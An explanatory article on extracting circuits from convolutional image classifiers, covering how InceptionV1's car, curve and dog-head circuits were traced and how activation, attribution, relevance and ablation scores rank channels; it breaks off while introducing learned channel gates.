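# Circuit extraction in convolutional image classifiers and what circuits show about the features behind object detection

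## What is a circuit in a convolutional image classifier?

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "minivan" or "tabby cat". The network computes these scores through a stack of layers, each with tens to thousands of channels. A channel is a filter that the network slides across the image, together with the grid of values this produces. A circuit is a small set of these channels, plus the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the part of the network that computes one thing, such as whether a car is present. Circuit extraction means selecting those channels and connections.

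Circuits are an idea from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a network does by its internal parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), begins the field's modern history with a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus, who made pictures of what the filters of an early classifier had learned. They found edges in the first layers and more complex patterns deeper down. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced circuits to the vision literature in *Zoom In*, which studies the weights that connect the channels. Looking at channels one at a time cannot show whether the network uses one feature to compute another, as Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*. An engineer would want to know this about a classifier that labels a husky as a wolf because there is snow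 in the picture.

### One photograph, layer by layer

Research on circuits often studies three classifiers. AlexNet (2012) is the shallowest. InceptionV1 (2014) runs filters of several sizes in parallel within each block. ResNet (2015) adds connections that skip over layers, which made much deeper networks trainable. Researchers usually train all three on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images.

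ResNet-50 is the 50-layer version of the network introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). When it processes a photograph of a car, it receives a crop of 224 by 224 pixels as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 channels. Each channel moves a window of 7 by 7 pixels over the crop in steps of two pixels, multiplies the numbers inside the window by a set of weights, and adds up the products. This operation, called convolution, produces a grid of 112 by 112 values for each channel, known as its activation map. If a channel's weights match a curved edge, its map will have high values along the rims of the wheels and low values on the flat door.

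Deeper layers do the same thing with the activation maps of the layer before in place of the colour grids. The value of channel *j* in layer *l* at position *p* is

$$a^{l}_{j}(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( b^{l}_{j} + \sum_{i} \sum_{d} K^{l}_{ij}(d)\; a^{l-1}_{i}(p+d) \Big)$$

The index *i* runs over all channels of the previous layer, and $a^{l-1}_{i}$ is the activation map of channel *i*. The kernel $K^{l}_{ij}$ is the small grid of weights (3 by 3, say) that connects channel *i* to channel *j*, and *d* runs over the cells of that grid. The bias $b^{l}_{j}$ is a constant that belongs to channel *j*. ReLU is the function that replaces any negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. (Where the window moves in steps of two, $p+d$ becomes $2p+d$. ResNet also rescales each channel before the ReLU, but after training this is a fixed multiplication and shift, which one can fold into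 the kernel and the bias.)

If a kernel weight is positive, activity in the earlier channel at that relative position raises the later channel's sum before ReLU, and if it is negative, lowers it. Suppose a channel takes input from only two others. At some position, the first has the value 2 and a weight of 0.6, the second has the value 1 and a weight of −0.4, and the bias is −0.5. The sum is 0.3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the first input drops from 2 to 1, the sum becomes −0.3, which ReLU turns into 0.

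After the first layer comes pooling, which shrinks a map by keeping one number per neighbourhood. ResNet keeps the maximum of each 3 by 3 patch, and the 112 by 112 maps become 56 by 56. From there on the maps get smaller and the channels more numerous. He and colleagues give these sizes for ResNet-50:

| Stage | Size of each activation map | Channels at the stage's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
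| 2 | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| 3 | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| 4 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |

Skip connections, which He and colleagues call shortcuts and others call residual connections, add a block's input to the output of its convolutions. A block of two or three convolutions takes in a stack of maps $x$, computes $F(x)$, adds $x$ channel by channel, and applies a ReLU to the sum $F(x) + x$. Channel 12 at the block's input therefore feeds channel 12 at its output without passing through a kernel, so a circuit diagram that shows only kernels leaves out a real path.

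At the end the network averages each of the 2,048 final maps over its 49 positions. The score of class *c* is then a weighted sum of these averages:

$$s_{c} = \beta_{c} + \sum_{j} w_{cj}\,\bar{a}_{j}$$

where $\bar{a}_{j}$ is the average of map *j*, $w_{cj}$ is the learned weight from channel *j* to class *c*, and $\beta_{c}$ is a constant. A last function, softmax, turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities that add up to one.

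Every weight and activation in this computation can be inspected, but there are so many that the computation is hard to understand. One 3 by 3 convolution in the last stage of ResNet-50 connects 512 input channels to 512 output channels, so it alone has 262,144 kernels.

### What "detecting an object" means

In most of computer vision, "object detection" means a different task. *OverFeat* (2013) describes a single system for three tasks and ranks them by difficulty. In classification, the system gives one label to the main object in the picture. In localization, it must also draw a box around that object, and it gets five guesses. In detection, it must find every object in the picture, whether there are many or none, and false alarms lower its score.

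A plain classifier does only the first of these. Its output contains no coordinates, and the averaging step discards the position of whatever activated the final channels. When Olah and colleagues describe a "car detecting neuron" in the middle of InceptionV1, they mean a channel that responds when a car is in view. The channel's activation map shows roughly where the response arose, but nothing in the network turns this into a box. The phrase also doesn't mean that the channel responds only to cars, since some channels respond to several unrelated things.

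The two senses are connected. Kaiming He and colleagues also used their deep networks in systems that draw boxes around objects, and they attribute a 28% relative improvement on COCO, a standard dataset for that task, to the deeper features. Channels like those in a classifier's car circuit may therefore be useful to a system that draws boxes around cars. But a circuit that ends in a class score doesn't include the parts of the system that place the box.

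### Features, circuits and two ways to probe them

Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning anything in the network that yields one number for a given image. In practice they mean a direction, which is a weighted combination of the channels in one layer and often just one channel. This definition does not require that a person can name the feature. Olah and colleagues make a separate, empirical claim that most features can be named (a curve, a floppy ear, a wheel), which they labelled "speculative". After spending thousands of hours with individual channels, they thought the claim held in the typical case, but they acknowledged a sceptical literature arguing that classifiers rely mainly on texture and local patterns.

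In all the definitions, a circuit is a subgraph of the network, with channels as nodes and connections as edges. The definitions differ in what the subgraph must do to count as a circuit.

- For Olah and colleagues, a circuit is a set of features and the weighted edges that run between them in the original network. They often study circuits of fewer than a dozen features.
- Rajaram and colleagues ask for a subgraph that builds an intermediate representation which later affects the output. They say outright that it need not account for most of any output behaviour.
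- Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, who work on language models, use the word for subgraphs that capture the majority of a behaviour.
- Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, speak of minimal subnetworks responsible for a behaviour, with components that are necessary for it, sufficient for it, or both.

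A "car circuit" that accurately describes some weights can meet the first definition but still fail the last if it explains little of why the network classifies an image as "minivan". It helps to check which definition a paper uses before comparing its circuit with another paper's.

Anani and colleagues also write extraction down as a function, which is a useful way to see what it depends on. An algorithm *A* takes a concept dataset *D*, a set of images that all contain the object or feature in question, and returns a one or a zero for every component of the network: in the circuit or out of it. The images are an argument of the function. Keep the network and swap the images, and the circuit may change. (The term "dataset" can mislead here, since nobody trains the network on these images. They only serve to elicit the behaviour.)

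Researchers use gradients and ablation to measure how much one channel matters to another channel or to a class score. The gradient is the rate at which the later quantity changes when the earlier activation changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. One backward pass gives the gradients of a score with respect to every channel, so computing them takes little compute. Ablation tests a channel's effect directly by overwriting its activation, running the rest of the network, and checking what changes. This requires a separate run for each channel. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) lists the usual replacements as zero, the channel's average over a dataset, or its value on another image.

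The gradient estimate can differ from the effect of setting an input to zero, even in the toy channel above. The output's slope with respect to the first input is 0.6, and that input has the value 2, so slope times activation gives an estimated contribution of 1.2. Setting the input to zero lowers the output from 0.3 to 0. This drop is only a quarter of the estimate because ReLU keeps the output from going below zero. Gradients describe how the output responds to small changes around the current activation, and setting a channel to zero may be a large change.

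### The procedure in five steps

Early researchers found visual circuits by inspecting weights and activations by hand, which *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) judges impractical for large models. Newer methods automate part of this work. Anani and colleagues describe the common pattern in three parts, and Conmy and colleagues describe it in three steps followed by an explanation. For convolutional classifiers, it is convenient to split the process into five steps, each of which requires the researcher to make a choice that the network doesn't determine.

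1. **Choose a target and a concept dataset.** The target can be a class score, a single channel, or something looser. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), in *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, take the output categories of AlexNet and extract the connections that go into each. Rajaram and colleagues wanted a circuit for cars in general, for which ImageNet has no class, and so they drew 100 images from four classes: cab, minivan, pickup and sports car. That is a reasonable stand-in for "car", but it is their stand-in, and it has no limousines in it. Anani and colleagues warn that a circuit from photographs of crocodiles on land may do badly on crocodiles in water.

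2. **Score the channels.** The researcher first settles the grain of the analysis, which might be whole channels, combinations of channels, or entire layers. Then comes the score itself. An activation map has many values and a ranking needs one, so someone must decide how to boil the map down and what to measure. For ResNet, Anani and colleagues try three scores (the activation, a gradient-based relevance, and the channel's rank on each image), and these need not favour the same channels.

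3. **Score the edges.** One can take the strength of a connection from the kernel, as Olah and colleagues do, and then it is the same for every image. Or one can measure how strongly one channel influences the next on the chosen images, as Rajaram and colleagues do, and then it depends on the concept dataset. Some methods score only channels and others only edges, and the method of Rajaram and colleagues picks its channels by their edge scores, which merges this step with the previous one. The researcher also decides which layers to include and which paths count as connections. Conmy and colleagues remark that the graph has to be faithful to the network's computation, but that this does not settle how to draw it. Residual connections are a good example.

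4. **Keep the highest.** A fixed number per layer, a fixed fraction, or everything above a threshold: all three are in use. Rajaram and colleagues kept five channels per layer for their car circuit. A rule of this kind returns five channels whether the layer has two that matter or fifty, so the size of such a circuit is no finding about the network. Thresholds avoid that problem and bring another, since small changes to them can yield different circuits, as Cirillo and colleagues note.

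5. **Name and test what remains.** To name a channel, researchers look at the images that activate it most, or compute an artificial image that does so, and choose a word such as "wheel". The word comes from the person. The test is usually ablation, and there are two versions of it. If the behaviour survives when one ablates everything outside the circuit, the circuit is sufficient. If the behaviour fails when one ablates the circuit and leaves the rest as it was, the circuit is necessary. Either result depends on the measure of "behaviour" and on the replacement value.

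The replacement value can determine whether an algorithm finds the right circuit. Conmy and colleagues tested their algorithm on two tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) that other researchers had built to carry out a known procedure, so the right circuit was known beforehand. The algorithm did poorly when it used activations from other inputs as replacements, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it used zeros. They still prefer activations from other inputs for ordinary networks, because they argue that zeros and averages push a network into states that no real input would produce.

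In the workflow that Conmy and colleagues describe, researchers repeat the five steps with a slightly different dataset or a different level of detail until they are satisfied with their explanation of the parts.

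## How was a car detector first traced through the weights?

In 2020 Olah and colleagues traced a car detector by hand. They picked one channel of InceptionV1 that responds to cars and looked at the kernels that feed it. Their essay opened a series in Distill, an online journal, about what researchers learn from studying a whole classifier channel by channel. The introduction to the series described InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 channels as few enough for a group effort and called the contents of the series "early stage exploratory research".

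The car channel is in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of the network. It takes its input from the previous layer, mixed4b.

### Reading a kernel

The weights between two layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a single kernel, a grid of weights that a person can look at. The car channel has far too many inputs for anyone to study every kernel, so the researchers studied only the inputs with the largest weights.

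A grid of weights means little without knowing what the input channel responds to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) label each channel not with a name but with a feature visualization, an image that an optimiser adjusts until the channel responds strongly. They compare this to a programmer taking apart a compiled program and having to invent variable names along the way.

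In the resulting diagram, the car channel has three input channels from mixed4b, which respond to windows, car bodies and wheels respectively. The kernels favour windows at the top of the grid and wheels at the bottom, where they usually appear in photographs of cars.

The top cells of a kernel multiply the input channel's values just above a given position, and the bottom cells multiply the values just below it. A positive weight in a top cell therefore raises the output when the feature appears above that position, and a negative weight lowers it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each kernel has only two cells. The window kernel has +0.5 above and −0.3 below, the wheel kernel has −0.3 above and +0.5 below, and the bias is −0.4.

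| In view | Window channel (above, below) | Wheel channel (above, below) | Sum | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Car on its roof | 0, 2 | 2, 0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Wall full of windows | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One row of windows | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The negative weights keep the channel from activating for the office block, which has windows in the wrong place as well as the right one. In the last row, where the bias is −0.4, windows alone activate the channel. With a bias of −1.2 they would not, although an upright car still would (the sum would be 0.8). So the kernels show which arrangement activates the channel most strongly, but not whether one part alone is enough.

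Voss and colleagues also visualized the car channel without selecting a few inputs. For each position in the kernel grid, they made one feature visualization from the combined weights to all input channels. The grid of pictures again shows windows above wheels. This is a useful check on the selection of inputs, but not an independent one, because it uses the same weights and the two groups of authors overlap. Voss and colleagues add that such a grid fails where one position responds to several very different things.

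An algorithm by Rajaram and colleagues later recovered the car circuit automatically. The car feature has its own channel in mixed4c, but in the next layer the network spreads it over channels that mostly respond to dogs.

### Curves and dog heads

The curve detectors are in mixed3b, a much earlier layer. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer.

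A 5 by 5 kernel connects an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. Its large positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative or near-zero weights. Olah and colleagues interpret this as a search for tangents, in which a small curve running in the matching direction at each point along the large curve excites the later channel. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so they inhibit the later channel. For the next member of the family, which responds to a slightly rotated curve, the pattern of weights is rotated too.

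This regularity is hard to explain by chance, and similar channels also appear in other networks. Olah and colleagues list curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNet as well as in InceptionV1. However, they call their evidence that networks share features anecdotal, and it covers a couple of low-level features but not cars.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found curve detectors at orientations that the individual channels miss, although Olah and colleagues had written that the channels jointly span all orientations. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions at a time. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the orientation of a curve as one continuous feature, which both the channels and the autoencoder's directions split into pieces. Its method can assign several dimensions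 to one feature, and it captured the whole range of orientations in a single block. If this is the better description, a circuit diagram with one node per curve channel shows the same feature many times.

The dog-head circuit is larger and spans four layers. ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many channels for parts of dogs. Among these channels, Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers. Later channels have positive weights from both pathways and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

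The kernels in this circuit also encode spatial detail. In the channels for a head with a neck, the head counts only if it is on the correct side. At the union step, the positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snouts can meet at one point.

A network could reach the same invariance more simply by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, so the two separate pathways are a real finding about how InceptionV1 works. Olah and colleagues note that parts of heads also influence the later channels more directly, bypassing both pathways. In the 2020 essay they announced a test of their account by editing the weights but had not yet reported one, so the evidence there for the dog-head circuit comes only from reading the weights.

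### Seven kinds of evidence for a curve detector

Olah and colleagues made a much longer case for the curve detectors. The table lists their seven arguments and marks those that depend on the circuit.

| Evidence | What the researchers found | Depends on the circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimised to excite the channel reliably contain curves | No |
| Dataset examples | ImageNet pictures that excite it strongly show curves in the expected orientation; moderate responses go with less perfect curves | No |
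| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves excite it only near that orientation, and straight lines or sharp corners do not excite it strongly | No |
| Joint tuning | As one rotates a picture, the channel's response fades and the neighbouring channel's response grows | No |
| Implementation | The weights into the channel amount to a method for detecting curves | Yes |
| Use | Channels that take input from it respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces | Yes |
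| Hand-set weights | A network with weights chosen by a person behaves much like the original | Yes |

Images show what the channel responds to. Feature visualization also gives a causal link, because the optimiser put everything in the picture there to raise the response. But images cannot easily rule out a second, rare trigger that nobody thought to try. The circuit helps with this because any other trigger would need its own path through the weights. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of such a path, although they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. They concluded that any other triggers must be rare or weak, but did not rule them out.

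Rohin Shah, who reviewed the series in the Alignment Newsletter, points out that the three arguments from circuits, if they work, support both the claim about curve detectors and the broader claim that people can understand circuits. This carries some risk of circularity, because someone who already believes that a channel detects curves will look for curves in its weights. The hand-set network is the best protection against that, because a wrong account of the algorithm would produce a network that doesn't work.

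The essay contains no comparable list for the car channel. Olah and colleagues say that some of the image tests become laborious for high-level features, since rendering a dog's head from many angles, for example, would require a 3D model. They recommend circuit arguments for these features because such arguments remain easy to apply. The evidence for the car detector therefore depends more on reading kernels than the evidence for the curve detectors does.

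### A curve circuit with hand-set weights

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) reconstructed curve detectors in *Curve Circuits*. According to Shah, one of them chose the weights without looking at those of the original network. The design starts with Gabor filters, which respond to short edges at a particular angle. These feed simple line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors. Those combine into the final curve detectors. At each stage, a channel has positive weights from channels that match the tangent of its shape.

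The hand-built circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but nobody had to choose each one separately, because the channels within a family are rotated copies of one design. Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces the amount one has to understand by a factor of about 50.

Cammarata and colleagues tested both versions on synthetic curves. The artificial channels' responses approximated those of the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations, but Shah reports that the artificial detectors are not as robust to colours and textures as the originals.

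This is strong evidence that the tangent algorithm can detect curves, and good evidence that something like it accounts for most of the curve detection in InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence that the published account is complete. The natural detectors can handle coloured and textured images, so some of their weights must do something that the hand-set weights do not. This isn't necessarily a failure of the method, but the part of the algorithm that a person could write down was the part that handles clean drawings.

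### What the method takes for granted

Reading a circuit from its largest weights assumes that larger weights matter more. Voss and colleagues note that there is also a long tail of small weights, which becomes impractical to inspect, and they write "We don't know" about how much of the explanation lies in them. Many small weights can together contribute more than a few large ones. If three inputs contribute 1 each and 500 others contribute 0.01 each, the three that appear in the diagram supply 3 of a total of 8.

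Large weights can also be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measured how weights in a small transformer affect the model's output and its error. The largest weight leading directly from the word fragment "IN" to a possible continuation favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so that weight only does harm. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, although for some features the largest weights were the useful ones. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output hardly worsened the model, so it does have a long tail of negligible weights, but finding them requires measuring their effects rather than their size.

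A one-layer language model is a long way from InceptionV1. Still, the weights in that experiment are products of matrices that pass through a narrow shared layer, and many of the kernels in the car, curve and dog-head diagrams have a similar origin. In InceptionV1 a 1 by 1 convolution often squeezes the input channels into a smaller number of bottleneck channels before the 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 convolution. With $U_{im}$ for the weight from input *i* to bottleneck channel *m*, and $K_{mj}(d)$ for the kernel from there to output *j*, the network computes

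$$z_j(p) = b_j + \sum_{d}\sum_{m} K_{mj}(d)\;\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(c_m + \sum_i U_{im}\,a_i(p+d)\Big)$$

where $b_j$ and $c_m$ are biases. The published diagrams instead show the multiplied-out weight

$$W_{ij}(d) = \sum_m U_{im}\,K_{mj}(d)$$

which ignores the ReLU in the middle. The reason for this shortcut is practical. Bottleneck channels often respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to name, while the wider layer before them is easier to interpret.

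The shortcut can hide a connection when the ReLU matters. Voss and colleagues give the example of a boundary detector in mixed3b that responds to a change between fine and coarse texture in either direction. Let *x* be the amount of fine texture on the left minus the amount on the right. One intermediate channel computes ReLU(*x*), another computes ReLU(−*x*), and the boundary detector adds them to get the absolute value of *x*, which is large for any strong contrast. But the multiplied-out weight is 1 − 1 = 0, which wrongly suggests that fine texture has no influence.

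Studying only the kernels also misses other parts of the network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes small errors in a popular copy of the network, in a layer that rescales activations. These errors changed the model's behaviour significantly, but comparing only the kernels of the two versions would not have revealed them.

Finally, a kernel is the same for every photograph, so it doesn't show how often its input is active. A large weight from a channel that is inactive on nearly all pictures of cars contributes almost nothing to recognising them. Measuring how much the windows matter for a set of minivans requires running photographs of them through the network and recording the activations.

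## How do extraction methods decide which channels are critical?

After the network has processed the photographs of minivans, an extraction method gives each channel a single score, ranks the channels by score, and labels those above a cutoff as critical. Several common scores do not measure whether the network would fail without these channels, although the word "critical" suggests that it would.

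In the formulas below, $a_j(p;x)$ is the value of channel *j* at position *p* on image *x*, *D* is the concept dataset, and *s* is the target, usually the score of one class before softmax.

### Activation and rank

The simplest score is the mean activation, which averages a channel's map over its *P* positions and then over the images:

$$A_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\big|a_j(p;x)\big|$$

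Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, use a relative of this score, the activation energy, which they compute on one image at a time:

$$E_j = \sqrt{\sum_{p} a_j(p)^2}$$

Squaring favours concentrated responses. Suppose two 7 by 7 maps both average 1. A map with the value 1 everywhere has an energy of 7, while a map with the value 49 at one position and zero elsewhere has an energy of 49. Energy therefore favours a channel that responds sharply to one small wheel more than the mean does.

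Both scores rely on activations in different channels having the same scale, which they may not have. In a network without skip connections, one could multiply a channel's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. Because ReLU preserves scaling by a positive factor, the channel's mean activation would become ten times as large, but every class score would stay the same. Rescaling channels in this way can completely change a ranking by activation without changing the network's behaviour. Channels that are active on all images, including those of minivans, also tend to score highly.

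Anani and colleagues also test a score based on rank. In its simplest form, one sorts the channels by activation on each image separately and averages their positions in the order:

$$\rho_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\mathrm{rank}_j(x)$$

where the most active channel has the highest rank. This limits the influence of odd images. A channel with the value 100 on one photograph in ten and 0 on the other nine has a mean of 10, so it beats a channel with the value 5 on all ten. By average rank it would usually lose. The price is that the size of a response no longer counts, only its place in the order, and the problem of scale remains.

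### Activation times gradient

Attribution brings in the rest of the network. It multiplies each activation by the gradient of the target and adds up the products over the map:

$$C_j(x) = \sum_{p} a_j(p;x)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j(p;x)}$$

Multiplying a channel's activations by their gradients and summing over the map gives a first-order estimate of how far the target score *s* would fall if the whole map were set to zero. Rescaling the channel doesn't affect the estimate, because multiplying its activations by ten divides their gradients by ten. The estimate assumes that *s* changes linearly as the activations go to zero. This is exactly true at the end of a ResNet, where the class score is a weighted sum of pooled activations.

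Suppose a network has only four channels at that point. On one photograph their pooled activations are 10, 2, 4 and 0, and their weights to "minivan" are 0.1, 3, −1 and 5.

| Channel | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Rank by activation | Rank by signed contribution | Rank by absolute contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
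| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Setting a channel to zero lowers the score by exactly that channel's contribution, so ranking channels by zero ablation gives the same order as ranking them by signed contribution. Channel 4 has the largest weight but contributes nothing to the score for this photograph.

Each method now keeps two channels and sets the rest to zero. Leaving aside the constant term, the full network's score is 3. Ranking by activation keeps channels 1 and 3 and gives a score of −3. Signed contribution keeps channels 1 and 2 and gives 7, while absolute contribution keeps channels 2 and 3 and gives 2. The signed ranking scores higher than the full network because it leaves out channel 3, which counts against a minivan and might respond to the open bed of a pickup. The absolute ranking comes closest to the full network's score. The choice between these two rankings depends on whether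 the circuit should explain the evidence for the class or how the network arrives at its score. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025), which presents a tool for browsing activations, lists negative contributions as one reason why the most important channels are hard to isolate.

The sign also matters when averaging contributions over a dataset. A channel that adds 3 to the score on half the images and subtracts 3 on the other half has an average contribution of zero, but an average absolute contribution of 3.

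The choice of target also affects which channels count as critical. If channel 2 adds 6 to the scores of all 1,000 classes, including "minivan", softmax returns the same probabilities with or without it. Attribution to the minivan score still ranks channel 2 first, even though it doesn't help distinguish minivans from other classes.

### Relevance propagated back from the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score at the output and works backwards. At each step, the method divides a channel's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their share of its sum:

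$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = b_j + \sum_k a_k\,w_{kj}$$

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same scores as attribution. Suppose that $R_j = a_j g_j$ in the later layer, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the target with respect to $a_j$. For an active channel, $a_j$ equals $z_j$ and cancels the denominator. For an inactive one, $R_j$ is zero. So $R_i$ is $a_i$ times the sum of $w_{ij}\,g_j$ over the active channels, which is $a_i$ times the gradient of the target with respect to $a_i$. The same step then works for the layer before. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) states the result for any network with piecewise linear activations.

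Variants of the method divide the relevance by other rules. They are not equivalent to attribution, and they are not always better. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) cites tests in which one popular variant gave the same result after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Scores that don't change in such a test are of little use for understanding the trained network.

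*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) replaces the gradient with a finite difference, comparing each activation with its value on a chosen reference input. For example, a ReLU with a bias of −10 and an input of 10.1 outputs 0.1. Activation times gradient credits the input with 10.1 and the bias with −10. The difference from a reference of zero credits the input with 0.1, the entire output. Shrikumar and colleagues note that activation times gradient also has an implicit reference of zero for every input. So a researcher who uses attribution has chosen a baseline, even if they don't report it.

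### Ablation and the choice of a replacement

One can also skip the estimate and measure the effect:

$$\Delta_j(x) = s(x) - s\big(x;\; a_j \leftarrow r_j\big)$$

The second term is the class score with the replacement $r_j$ in channel *j*. Ablation doesn't require a straight-line assumption, but it takes many runs. Anani and colleagues choose among 3,840 channels of ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, with 50 images per class. Ablating every channel on every image would take 192,000 runs per class, compared with 50 forward and backward passes for attribution.

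A channel's measured effect depends on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose the four channels in the example have average activations of 9, 0.5, 4 and 0 over all images. Replacing each activation with its average instead of zero changes the effects from 1, 6, −4 and 0 to 0.1, 4.5, 0 and 0. Channel 3 drops out because its activation on this photograph equals its average. It still subtracts 4 from the "minivan" score, but it does so on a typical image too, much like a constant. Mean ablation therefore measures how a channel's contribution differs from its contribution on a typical image, while zero ablation measures the whole contribution. Mean ablation is usually more useful for finding out what sets minivans apart.

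Zeroing causes more trouble in earlier layers. Imagine a channel whose value is between 8 and 10 on every image, and a later channel that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,a - 4 + r)$$

where *r* is the input from the rest of the network and lies between 0 and 2. In normal operation $0.5\,a$ roughly cancels the −4, so the later channel passes *r* along. If one sets *a* to zero, the sum is never above −2, and the later channel is inactive on every image. Zeroing has blocked *r* as well, and the earlier channel looks vital although it carried almost no information about the picture. With 9 as the replacement, the later channel keeps working.

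Khakzar and colleagues defend zero as the baseline for activations. In ReLU networks most activations are zero and a positive one indicates that a feature is present, so they take zero to mean that the feature is missing. They consider zero better justified as a baseline for activations than a black image is for pixels. The argument is convincing for a channel that is inactive on most photographs, but much less so for one whose activation averages 9.

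Average activations can be unnatural too. If a channel's activation *a* is 0 on half the images and 4 on the other half, no image produces the average of 2. A later channel that computes ReLU(*a* − 3) outputs 0 or 1 on real images, but always 0 under mean ablation. Similarly, the average map of a wheel channel has a faint response along the bottom of the picture, without the strong local response that a wheel produces.

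Resampling ablation replaces a channel's activation map with its map from another image, so each replacement is one the network produces on a real image. The combination of maps may still be unusual, such as a minivan's window map with a goldfish's wheel map. The result varies with the image sampled, so researchers average over many samples. It also depends on the pool of images. If the input is a car, replacements from other cars remove only what distinguishes it from them, while replacements from all of ImageNet remove most of what identifies it as a car.

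Researchers on language models often test components by copying activations between runs on two prompts that differ in one detail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that copying an activation from the altered run into the normal run tests whether a component is necessary, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is sufficient. This is harder in vision because a photograph of a car rarely comes with a matching photograph of the same street without the car.

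### Redundancy

Suppose either of two channels is enough to activate a later one. Shrikumar and colleagues give the smallest example:

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - u - v)$$

At *u* = *v* = 1, the expression inside the ReLU is −1, so *y* is 1. A small change in *u* or *v* leaves the expression negative, so both gradients are zero. Setting either channel alone to zero brings the expression to 0, and *y* is still 1. Attribution and single ablations therefore both assign zero to each channel. Removing both channels together, however, lowers *y* from 1 to 0.

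If a network has two interchangeable wheel channels, a method that ablates channels one at a time would drop both, because the network can still detect wheels when either one is removed. Ablating pairs would reveal that the two channels matter, but 3,840 channels form about 7.4 million pairs, and this method would still miss a set of three interchangeable channels.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, handles this by averaging over all the orders in which one could add the channels. If *u* comes first it raises *y* from 0 to 1, and if it comes second it adds nothing, so its value is 0.5. The same holds for *v*. For a real layer the number of combinations is hopeless. Khakzar and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, which scale a whole layer's activations up from zero and average the gradient along the way:

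$$I_j = a_j\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

In the toy network, the gradient is 1 until α reaches one half and 0 from there on, so each channel again scores 0.5. They approximate the integral with 50 steps, so the better score takes about 50 times as much computation as plain attribution.

The opposite case is a later channel that needs both inputs, such as ReLU(*u* + *v* − 1) for windows and wheels together. At *u* = *v* = 1 the output is 1, and removing either input reduces it to 0. Single ablations then assign each input channel an effect of 1, for a total of 2, which is twice the output. Integrated gradients again assign 0.5 to each. The sum of single-channel effects can therefore be far smaller or far larger than the score being explained.

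Redundancy also means there may be no unique circuit to find. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models, all for the same copying task. The circuits contained different edges, but in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. The researchers attribute the differences to many edges being individually dispensable. An algorithm that removes edges one by one has to keep some of these and drop others, and small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps. They did not run an equivalent experiment on an image classifier, but their argument does not depend on language.

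### The critical-path papers

In 2018 Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, proposed to learn which channels matter. They attach a gate to every channel, a number λ that multiplies its activation map, and adjust all the gates for one image at a time so as to minimise

$$L\big(f(x),\, f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma\sum_k |\lambda_k|_1, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

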